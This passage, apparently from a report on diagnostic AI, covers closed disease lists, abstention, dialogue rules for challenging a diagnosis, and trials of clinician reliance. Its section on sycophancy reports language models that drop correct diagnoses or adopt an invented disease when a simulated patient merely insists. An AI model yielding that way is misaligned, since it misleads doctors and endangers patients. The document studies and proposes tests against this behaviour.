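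2. The antibody test could change that. A positive result would reduce leukemia to 0.8 percent, and a negative one would raise it to 37 percent. The test is worth doing.
3. The antibody is present. The only test left is the white cell count, and a high count would merely double the odds of leukemia, to about 1.5 percent. The doctor can stop.

Checking one test at a time can miss a pair of results that would together move the probability across the decision threshold, so the system should also check combinations when the probability is close to that threshold. It should report the threshold as well as the probability.

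A language model may stop gathering evidence for reasons unrelated to how sure it is or what would change its answer. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) measures which diagnosis a model favours separately from how ready it is to submit one, and warns that the leading diagnosis may be wrong even when it is far ahead of the next. A tester should therefore record what was still unknown each time the model stopped, and check whether another result would have changed its answer.

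### Why a closed list forces a wrong answer

All these calculations assume that the patient has one of the diseases on the system's list. Heckerman writes that the simple Bayesian programs before MYCIN made this assumption by treating their hypotheses as "mutually exclusive and exhaustive". Such a program applies Bayes' theorem by dividing each disease's score by the total for all of them, so the results add up to 100 percent however badly every disease fits. Suppose a program knows two diseases, equally common, and the patient's findings would occur in one in 1,000 patients with the first and one in 10,000 with the second. The program gives the first disease 91 percent, so the doctor sees a confident diagnosis even though neither disease explains the findings well.

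Adding an entry for "something else" helps. If that entry starts at 10 percent and the findings would occur in 5 percent of such patients, it ends at 91 percent and the first disease falls to 8 percent. But that 5 percent is a guess, because nobody can collect statistics on the patients of an unnamed disease. Chelsom's program did something similar with better-defined entries, including "measurement error" and "normal blood gases", so odd readings did not have to count as evidence of a disorder.

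Tabassum and Kaiser's chatbot covers 14 conditions, among them malaria, viral fever and migraine, but not meningitis. Someone with meningitis who reports a fever and a headache will receive a ranking of other conditions. The reported accuracy, with the right condition among the top three every time, doesn't reflect this problem because the test included only the 14 listed conditions. They say that the chatbot is not meant for clinical diagnosis, which is fair, but the same problem would affect any product with a closed list.

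### Recognising an unfamiliar case

The system can easily catch some unfamiliar cases by comparing the patient's age, sex and type of scanner with those in the cases used to develop it. For example, if it learned only from adults and the patient is a child, it can warn the doctor. For less obvious differences, it can measure how far the new case lies from the most similar development cases, and warn the doctor if that distance is greater than it is for 99 percent of the development cases. With this threshold, about 1 percent of ordinary patients will also trigger the warning.

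Neither check can detect an unlisted disease that produces ordinary findings. A person with early meningitis may have the same fever and headache as thousands of people with influenza, so the case looks familiar even if the system doesn't list meningitis. Only someone who knows what the system leaves out can spot the problem. The answer to the scope question should therefore name the diseases the system covers and any dangerous diseases with similar symptoms that it doesn't cover.

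### The price of refusing to answer

A system that recognises its limits should be able to decline to answer. In their second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose the replacement in 38 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 19 percent and Llama-3-8B in 16 percent. Otherwise, the models almost always picked a wrong option.

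The wording may have made the models look worse than they were. The questions kept all their clinical information and lacked only the right answer, so a model that had worked out the diagnosis could reasonably have rejected the claim that there was too little information. It might have chosen "none of these" instead. GPT-5 also lowered its average stated confidence from 81 to 69 percent, and a hospital could have used that drop to withhold some of the answers itself. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4o, but it gave wrong answers with high confidence in 19 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o.

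Withholding answers has a drawback, which the 200 invented cases from the calibration check can illustrate. The hospital sets a minimum confidence, and the system gives no diagnosis below it.

| Minimum confidence | Diagnoses given | Wrong diagnoses given | Error rate | Correct diagnoses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 63 | 31.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 160 | 47 | 29.4% | 24 |
| 80% | 100 | 26 | 26.0% | 63 |
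| 90% | 50 | 12 | 24.0% | 99 |

At the strictest setting, the system declines to diagnose three in four patients, and almost a quarter of the diagnoses it does make are wrong. Refusal works poorly because the system is almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Correcting its confidence figures so that 95 percent becomes 76 percent would not help, since the same patients would remain in the top band. Any system can avoid errors by refusing everyone, so a manufacturer that advertises a low error rate should also have to state how often its system refuses.

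A system that cannot make an exact diagnosis can still give a partial answer. When no disorder was likely enough, Chelsom's program printed "I am unable to diagnose", followed by the class of disorder in question. When it could not separate the subtypes of a disorder, it named the broader class instead, such as respiratory alkalosis without the degree of compensation. It did this in ten of 60 test cases. Its exact diagnosis matched the expert's in 33 cases, and in six more the broader class included the expert's diagnosis. The doctor could then see which part of the diagnosis the program could defend and which part still needed investigation.

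## Setting the rules of the exchange

A system can answer each of the seven questions well and still fail to defend its diagnosis. Suppose it tells a doctor that the woman with suspected anemia is unlikely to have leukemia because her blood contains no blasts. The laboratory then withdraws that result, but the system continues to report the same confidence because no rule requires it to revisit its earlier answer. The designer therefore also has to decide who may say what and when, and what each statement commits them to.

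### Moves, conditions and commitments

A set of rules for such an exchange is called a dialogue system. It consists of the moves each party can make (such as claiming, challenging or withdrawing), the conditions for making them, and a store of each party's commitments.

Bex and Walton propose a system with ten moves and sixteen rules. Some of the rules distinguish a challenge from a request for an explanation in a way that a program can check. A player may challenge a statement only if the other player is committed to it and the challenger is not. A player may request an explanation of a statement only if both players are committed to it. After a challenge, the other player must either give an argument or withdraw the statement.

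A program using these rules can classify "Why anemia?" by checking whether the doctor has already accepted the diagnosis. If the doctor hasn't indicated whether they accept it, the program still has to ask.

### Walton's three stages

*A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011) divides the conversation into an opening, an explanation stage and a closing. Each move has conditions that determine when someone may make it and which moves must follow. The explainer starts with a statement that both parties accept, and the listener asks for an explanation of it. The explainer gives one or admits that they cannot. The listener then asks for more or says that they understand.

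People sometimes claim to understand an explanation when they don't. Walton suggests that the explainer then switch to an examination and question the listener. A diagnostic system could ask the doctor which blood result would make leukemia more likely, but few emergency doctors would tolerate being tested. It makes more sense for the doctor to examine the system. Bex and Walton describe examinations in which the questioner looks for inconsistencies in earlier replies, which is how a doctor would catch the system that ignored the withdrawn blood result.

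*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) extends Walton's system so that either party can reply to any earlier move as well as the latest one. It also adds a list of the explainer's commitments and a list of the statements the listener has asked about and not yet understood. The explanation counts as successful when the second list is empty, although Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that this does not prove the listener has understood.

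The second list also prevents circular answers, because the explainer can't explain one statement by citing another that is still on the list. Suppose the doctor asks why the red cells are spherical, and the system replies that an antibody has damaged them. If the doctor then asks for evidence of the antibody, the system can't cite the spherical cells. However, the rule compares logical formulas, so it would miss the repetition if a language model wrote "spherocytes" instead of "spherical red cells". A medical version would have to compare coded findings.

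The listener can also switch from requesting explanations to arguing, by challenging a premise or offering a counter-argument. Arioua and Croitoru prove that an explanatory dialogue must end if each statement has finitely many explanations and each explanation is finite. The proof relies partly on a rule that listeners who say they have understood cannot take it back. That would be a bad rule for diagnosis, because a doctor who accepts a blood result may later learn that someone mixed up the samples. It is better to let the doctor reopen the point, even at the risk of a long conversation.

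### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng, in *A Dialogue Game for Dialectical Interaction with Expert Systems*, wanted a session with an expert system to resemble a discussion with a colleague, perhaps a junior one. They first tried a game by the logician Mackenzie, but it gave every premise the same status and soon produced very clumsy sentences. They then turned to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divides an argument into parts with different functions:

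- the claim
- the data, which are the facts behind the claim
- the warrant, a rule that connects the data to the claim
- the backing, which supports the warrant
- the rebuttal, an exception that would set the warrant aside

In their game, the commitments form a graph with a place for each part of an argument. When one party challenges a claim, the other must supply the data, the warrant or a rebuttal, or withdraw the claim. Any part can then become the claim of a smaller argument.

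In one example about sterilising surgical instruments, a questioner asks whether boiling water will kill certain germs. The expert says no, because the germs die at 103°C and water boils at 100°C. The questioner objects that this water was boiled in Portsmouth, where water boils at 104°C because it is chalky. The questioner knows less about germs than the expert but more about the local water, and so can supply an exception to the expert's argument.

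Bench-Capon and colleagues rightly put "fact" in quotation marks when they describe the questioner's contribution, because the chalk in tap water raises its boiling point by far less than a tenth of a degree. The rules of the game ensure that a challenge receives the right kind of reason, but not that the reason is true. A diagnostic system should therefore be able to ask the doctor for grounds and a warrant too.

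Toulmin's data and warrant correspond to the grounds and warrant questions, and his rebuttal covers part of the contrary-findings question. Bench-Capon and colleagues left out his qualifier, the "probably" or "possibly" attached to a claim, so their graph cannot record confidence. A medical version would need to restore the qualifier.

### Remembering the last answer

Follow-up questions are often short. In 1989 Johanna Moore and William Swartout described a planner that could answer them because it kept the plan of its last answer. Paris explains how the approach works in the adviser for Lisp programmers. The planner starts with a goal, such as persuading the user to make a change, and chooses a strategy from a library. It divides the goal into smaller ones until each corresponds to a sentence. It then saves the plan, including the purpose of each sentence, the planner's assumptions about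 what the user knows, and the strategies it could have used instead.

When the user types "Why?" a second time, MYCIN's method would move up to the next goal. Most people, though, would be asking about the last thing they were told, and the planner can use its saved plan to interpret the question that way. When the user later responds to a definition with just "Huh?", the plan shows that the definition was meant to explain a term, so the planner tries another strategy and gives examples. In a diagnostic system, a "Why?" that follows "panagglutinin favours anemia" would probably be a warrant question.

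Moore and Paris leave open whether a system may discard parts of a conversation. A system that has to defend its diagnosis can discard the wording of its answers, but it must keep any commitment the doctor might act on.

When a recommendation doesn't convince the user, the planner looks for a better way to explain it but never reconsiders it. A system that is accountable for a diagnosis must also be able to withdraw it when the user has the better argument.

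### Closing by consent

*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) describes a dialogue game for several medical experts, who may be people or programs. The game has separate moves for requesting an explanation, a justification and a clarification. An expert who can't justify a conclusion has to retract it.

In an invented example, three experts discuss a tired 48-year-old woman who has gained weight. One suspects depression and another an underactive thyroid. Two of them want to end the discussion, but the third refuses because nobody has responded to a proposal to measure T3, a thyroid hormone. Under the rules, anyone can keep the discussion open by pointing to a statement that still needs a reply.

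Under the game's rules, every unchallenged statement counts as agreed when the discussion closes. This may be fair among assertive colleagues, but a busy doctor can't be expected to challenge every doubtful sentence a program prints.

Shaheen and colleagues derived 14 requirements from 14 articles on how medical experts communicate, built a web prototype of a game, and ran a formative user study, an early study meant to improve the design. They report that the game met the experts' needs for collaboration. This result does not show whether the game leads to more accurate diagnoses.

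### A minimal protocol for challenges

The following protocol combines parts of these systems with the seven questions. It is a synthesis, and nobody has tested it.

1. **Opening.** The system states its diagnosis and its confidence. It is committed to both, and to every reason it gives later.
2. **Challenging.** The doctor may ask any of the seven questions about any commitment, at any time and without giving a reason. If the wording is ambiguous, the system states how it has interpreted the question.
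3. **Replying.** The system must answer, concede or say "I cannot tell". An answer may not depend on a statement that is itself still under challenge.
4. **Conceding.** When the system withdraws a statement, it recalculates everything that depended on it and reports what has changed.
5. **Changing the diagnosis.** The system may do this only because of a new or corrected finding, or an argument against one of its steps. It must identify the finding or argument.
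6. **Closing.** Only the doctor can end the exchange. The system first lists the challenges it could not answer. Silence does not count as agreement, and the doctor can reopen any point.

The third rule is the core of the protocol. The table shows when the system should concede and when it should report that it cannot tell.

| Question | Concede if | Say "I cannot tell" if |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A cited finding is wrong or belongs to another patient | The system has no record of its steps |
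| Warrant | The source does not support the link | It has neither a source nor a mechanism |
| Rivals | The rival fits better once an error is corrected | It never examined the rival |
| Contrary findings | It overlooked the finding | It doesn't know whether the disease could cause the finding |
| Confidence | Past cases show that the figure is too high | Nobody has compared its figures with outcomes |
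| Change | It advised stopping although a missing test could change the diagnosis | It can't estimate the effect of the test |
| Scope | The patient falls outside the group it was built for | It has no description of that group |

A system that replies "I cannot tell" keeps its diagnosis but does not defend it on the point in question. Without this option, a system with no answer would have to withdraw a diagnosis that might be correct or make up a reason for it.

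The anemia case shows how the rules work together. The system starts with odds of 16 to 1 for anemia over leukemia, the invented figure from the earlier calculation after correcting for double counting. The doctor asks why it isn't leukemia. The system cites the antibody and the absence of blasts, and adds that the high white cell count favours leukemia. The doctor replies, "I still think it's leukemia." The reply contains no finding or argument, so the system keeps its diagnosis and asks for the doctor's reasons.

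The doctor then learns that the laboratory has withdrawn the blast result because the slide was unreadable. The system concedes the point and recalculates. When the doctor asks how often it has been right at this level of confidence, it replies that it cannot tell, because nobody has recorded the outcomes. Before the exchange ends, the system lists the missing blast result and the unchecked confidence figure. The doctor orders a new slide, which shows blasts.

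| Event | Odds of anemia to leukemia | Points still open |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers the rivals question | 16 to 1 | None |
| The doctor insists on leukemia | 16 to 1 | The doctor's reason |
| The laboratory withdraws the blast result | 2 to 1 | Whether there are blasts |
| The doctor asks about past accuracy | 2 to 1 | Blasts; past accuracy |
| The new slide shows blasts | 1 to 11 | Past accuracy |

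The doctor was right about leukemia from the start, but the system was right to keep its diagnosis until there was a reason to change it.

### What language models do when contradicted

Language models often break the fifth rule. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy". *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured it in nine models using 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and published case reports. Each model read a case and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then disputed the result three times without adding any clinical information. In most versions, the patient claimed to have a particular disease, either a close alternative to the right answer, an unrelated disease or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

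Across these three kinds of false belief, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2 percent of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5 percent. The models varied widely, as the results for four of them show.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a close alternative | Adopted an invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
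| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with additional medical training, which seems to have helped. The first two models were the current free versions of widely used chat assistants, so the problem isn't limited to old or small models.

Patients who expressed mild doubt without naming any disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0 percent of conversations on average. They changed it more often than most of the patients who argued for a specific disease. The patient who changed it most often, in 85.7 percent of conversations, claimed to have a rare disease and a history of being dismissed by doctors.

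The models often abandoned diagnoses even when they had stated high confidence in them. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5. After a bare objection, the models abandoned between 26.7 percent (MedGemma) and 93.5 percent (Llama-3.1-8B) of the diagnoses they had rated 5. Some of this was ordinary instability, since GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 19.5 percent of such diagnoses and Mistral-7B 56.5 percent when the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question. For most of the models, however, that figure was at most 11.4 percent, so the objection itself must have caused most of the changes.

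Most changes happened after the patient's first objection. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on medical models that read images, summarises two other 2026 studies of medical conversations in which many models also gave in to the first objections.

These experiments were limited to short English conversations with simulated patients, and Manoranjan and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning. A doctor might also object differently from a patient.

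### Dropped answers and corrected ones

A changed diagnosis can be an improvement, since the first may have been wrong. On the exam cases, Manoranjan and colleagues found that accuracy fell by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model, when the patient insisted on a close alternative. These are net losses: a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100, drops 20 of them and corrects five wrong ones loses 15 points, as does one that drops 15 right answers and corrects none.

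Researchers distinguish regressive sycophancy, where the model gives up a right answer, from progressive sycophancy, where it gives up a wrong answer for the right one. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measures only regressive sycophancy in its longer conversations, because it keeps only those that began with a right answer from the model. A hospital testing a system should count both kinds, but should give little credit for corrections made when the user insisted without giving a reason, because a model that agrees with every objection will correct a mistake whenever the user happens to be right.

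### Changing for a reason

A diagnosis should change because of a finding or an argument, not because someone insists. A doctor who believes the patient has leukemia will probably repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the odds of leukemia.

The first objection differs because the doctor has seen the patient and may have noticed something nobody entered. The system should ask what it was. If the doctor has only a hunch, the system can record it as an opinion and show the odds with and without it. The way MYCIN handled the physician's suggestion of E. coli shows the danger of mixing an opinion with the other evidence.

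An ordinary language model keeps no separate record of its commitments. It generates each reply from the text of the conversation, including the user's objections. A designer can add such a record with a program that stores the findings and the reasoning steps, and blocks a new diagnosis unless the model cites a change in the findings or an argument against a recorded step. The program should also rerun the case with the updated findings but without the objection. If the diagnosis changes only when the objection is present, and the objection contains no argument, the user's insistence caused the change.

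A system can also fail by never conceding. One that ignored everything said after its first answer would score perfectly on a test that measures how often it drops its answers, but it would be dangerous. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a model that holds its position without explaining why the user is wrong earns only a 3. To earn a 5, it must explain the clinical basis for disagreeing without giving in or becoming "unhelpfully rigid".

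A fair test needs two versions of each conversation. In one, the user objects without giving a reason, and in the other, the user reports a result that should change the diagnosis. Suppose system A keeps 95 of 100 correct diagnoses in the first version but updates only 40 of 100 in the second, while system B keeps 85 and updates 90. A test of sycophancy alone would favour system A, even though system A fails to update in 60 of the 100 cases where it should.

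Yielding is also a problem when the doctor's first idea is wrong. In *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*, Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to confirm a doctor's hypothesis instead of challenging it. Their prototype, Diagnostic Dialogue, lets the doctor choose whether the model guides them through structured reasoning, asks probing questions, or presents alternative diagnoses with evidence. They tried it at a surgical centre in Tuscany on complex cases selected for the purpose, and compared the conversations with those of an ordinary language model. The case studies illustrate how the prototype raised objections where the ordinary model had agreed. Because the cases were selected, they can't show how often this would help, and Guiducci and colleagues say randomised trials are still necessary.

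## Testing whether the answers help the people who ask

A system could follow every rule of the exchange and answer all seven questions faithfully without improving doctors' decisions. Only an experiment with doctors can show whether its answers help them accept right diagnoses and reject wrong ones. Many experiments have measured something easier, such as whether doctors trusted the system or agreed with it more often.

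### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Clinicians can over-rely on a system by accepting a wrong diagnosis or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one. Medical researchers often call over-reliance "automation bias". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, uses "appropriate reliance" to mean that a clinician avoids both errors because their confidence follows the system's reliability.

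Suppose a system diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly. The table gives invented results for doctors who see only the diagnosis and for doctors who also see one of two kinds of explanation.

| | Diagnosis only | With explanation A | With explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 56 | 64 | 76 |
| Right diagnoses rejected (under-reliance) | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted (over-reliance) | 8 | 16 | 4 |
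| Wrong diagnoses rejected | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Agreement with the system** | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| **Good decisions** | 68 | 68 | 92 |

Both explanations raise agreement from 64 to 80 percent, but only explanation B helps. Explanation A makes doctors more willing to accept any diagnosis the system proposes, so they accept eight more right diagnoses and eight more wrong ones. A hospital that measured only agreement could not tell which explanation helps.

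Asking doctors how much they trust the system is no substitute for measuring how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24 percent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

### The early evidence

The MYCIN group's survey of physicians, which Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981, measured only how much physicians wanted explanations. Ye and Johnson tested the effect of explanations in 1995, with 20 practising auditors and a simulated expert system for auditing. They compared a trace of the system's steps, a justification of the reasoning behind those steps, and an account of the system's overall strategy. Of the three, justification most increased the auditors' acceptance of the system's conclusions.

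This somewhat supports storing answers to the warrant question, since a bare list of steps persuaded people less. But the outcome measured was acceptance, and explanation A in the table would also have scored well on that.

### When the model is wrong

In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to recognise pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model's predictions came with explanations for 226 clinicians and without them for 231.

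Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and explanations did not undo the harm.

The explanations were visual, and the clinicians could not ask questions about them. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on that kind of explanation, but weaker evidence about a system that can also give reasons for rejecting a competing diagnosis.

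Later work on medical images is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

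Some experiments cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a doctor who accepted all of it would get a perfect score. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

In 11 of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One of these studies included both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved its combined measure of accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so they can help clinicians judge whether to accept a system's conclusions.

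### Planted errors and warning lights

Language models raise the same problem, and their answers are more persuasive. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each of the 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

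Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 percent with error-free AI advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Flawed advice lowered the physicians' scores even though they had AI training and were free to ignore the advice.

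The trial had no group working without AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. Bad recommendations may therefore do less harm than this when compared with working unaided.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a possible remedy. The trial again used six cases and three planted errors, this time with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages of three other language models' judgements. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

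The ratings served as a measure of confidence from outside the system, which makes sense when a system is a poor judge of its own answers. But testing the method on planted errors may make it look better than it is. Three other models will often detect an error that a researcher has inserted, since they would not have made it themselves, but they are less likely to detect errors that language models tend to have in common.

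### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

A system may answer the warrant question by citing a source that the doctor can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested what doctors do with such sources. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks and attaches passages to its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then read CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

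| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong at first** | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

By these counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. A physician who copied every answer would have done better on average than these physicians did while catching none of CORA's errors, so a test that reports only accuracy would reward copying.

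The citations influenced both kinds of behaviour. The table shows how often physicians made the better choice, depending on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | Better choice | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Change | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right | Keep | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

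A good answer to the warrant question should display the passage, but that is therefore not a sufficient safeguard. The physicians saw the passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues note that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question. They recommend testing systems that indicate whether a source contains that evidence or is only about the same topic.

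The strongest result depends on only 48 decisions, and its cause is uncertain. Physicians judged the passages after reading CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations. Some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

### More confident but not clearly more accurate

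In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied AICare, a system that draws a curve of the patient's risk over successive visits and lists the measurements that influenced it most. Clinicians can click on a measurement to see its history, and a language model adds a written summary. Sixteen nephrology and obstetrics clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary digital record. They estimated dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year or the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies, so the task was prediction rather than diagnosis.

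Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and the clinicians reported less mental effort. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, all at one hospital, and it rose from 62.5 to 72.5 percent. Each clinician had five cases in each condition, so the number of correct answers rose from 25 to 29 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

The results for junior clinicians are a reason for caution, though far from proof of harm. The three juniors in this group gave 11 correct answers out of 15 without AICare and nine with it. Among all seven juniors in the study, average confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69. A larger trial should check whether the system makes junior clinicians more confident without making them more accurate.

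The study deliberately included cases that the model had got wrong, but the accuracy figures combine them with the others. At this hospital the model was wrong in two of the ten cases, so each clinician encountered an average of only one error while using it.

The interviews suggest which errors clinicians notice. A chief physician lost trust when the written summary mentioned digestive disease, although the patient's record showed none. Another clinician said the system's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". Clinicians evidently compared the system's reasons with what they already knew. This comparison works well for catching absurd reasons, but it would not catch a wrong diagnosis supported by plausible ones.

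### What doctors' opinions of an explanation can show

Having doctors rate explanations takes less work than measuring their decisions. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight neurology and epilepsy specialists to assess three kinds of explanation, using ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. One kind named the two findings that most supported the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out each rival diagnosis. These correspond closely to the grounds, change and rivals questions.

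The researchers edited some of the explanations before the doctors saw them. If the findings that had most influenced the model were not on a list that medical experts had approved for that diagnosis, the researchers substituted less influential findings that were on it. This makes the explanations more sensible, but it hides the evidence that would show a doctor the model was relying on something irrelevant. A test of whether explanations expose errors has to leave that evidence in.

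In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by physicians and others by language models. The physicians rated models with higher medical benchmark scores more favorably, but the effect shrank as those scores rose, so physicians may notice little difference between a good model and a better one. The ratings also describe a model's general ability, whereas a physician acting on a diagnosis needs to know whether that diagnosis is wrong.

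### Letting doctors ask what they like

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine who had access to a language model with others who used conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it for a first or a second opinion, but the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

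These trials show that a capable model and a doctor who is free to use it do not automatically perform better together. The trials compare overall performance, so they cannot show how often a doctor's question exposed a wrong diagnosis.

Barbu and colleagues more carefully isolated the effect of asking questions. They built two interfaces to the same model, which predicts heart disease from 13 items of patient data. One was a dashboard, and the other let users type questions in their own words. Both offered the same explanations, including how each finding influenced the prediction and how changing one would affect it. In the conversational version, a language model only chooses which calculation to run. A separate program prints the result using a fixed template. The language model never receives the result, so it cannot misreport it.

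Five people with healthcare backgrounds, from students to practising clinicians, tried both a conversational interface and a dashboard. They found conversation easier to start with, but liked seeing more information at once on the dashboard. All three who gave interviews wanted the two combined. Five people are too few to establish a difference in performance, and the tasks involved understanding the model's output rather than catching its mistakes. The study design is still worth copying, because it separates the benefit of asking a question from the benefit of having the information.

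### How often doctors ask

In 1989 Gilbert found that people seldom asked computers for explanations. The recent trials give some newer figures on how often people consult a system, but none counts how often they challenge its diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians in the Pakistani trial consulted ChatGPT when they were free to ignore it.

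The AICare study comes closer, because it analysed screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians. On average, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for the juniors. They also moved between past and current data more often, 1.69 times compared with 0.40. The seniors had more knowledge of their own to check the output against, and they checked it more. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only three juniors.

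A more serious problem is that a doctor who finds a wrong diagnosis plausible may have no reason to question it, although a question would be most useful then. Gilbert argued that people mostly ask when they cannot account for a result themselves. The system should therefore show the strongest finding against its diagnosis and the closest rival diagnosis with every result. A test should also record how doctors behave when nobody tells them to ask questions.

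### A test plan

The following plan combines planted errors with the seven questions. It is a proposal that nobody has tried.

1. **Choose the cases.** Collect past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including some that the system got right and some that it got wrong by itself. Create further errors by swapping a laboratory result, removing the true disease from the system's list or adding a colleague's mistaken opinion. The system then reaches the wrong diagnosis by its usual process, so its records contain the fault. Ordering it to defend a wrong answer would test only how well it can pretend.
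2. **Ask all seven questions about every diagnosis.** Use the same wording for right and wrong diagnoses. Clinicians who do not know which are which score each answer from 0 (nothing a doctor could check) to 2 (a reason that survives checking). They also guess whether the diagnosis is right, to show how well the blinding worked.
3. **Assign doctors at random to three groups.** One group sees the diagnosis and its confidence figure. Another also reads the answers to the seven questions, and the third can question the system freely. Every doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the system's and gives a final decision with a reason.
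4. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Report the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors reject and the share of right diagnoses that they reject, for each group separately.
5. **Log the questions.** Record which questions the third group asked, and how many wrong diagnoses they accepted without asking anything.

The scores from the second step show whether the defence distinguishes right diagnoses from wrong ones. If answers about wrong diagnoses score as highly as answers about right ones, doctors cannot learn much by questioning the system. High scores also don't prove that the answers are faithful, so the removal tests described earlier are still needed.

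A doctor should get credit for catching an error only if the stated reason would justify rejecting the diagnosis. A language model that drops a wrong diagnosis just because the doctor insists would probably have dropped a correct one too.

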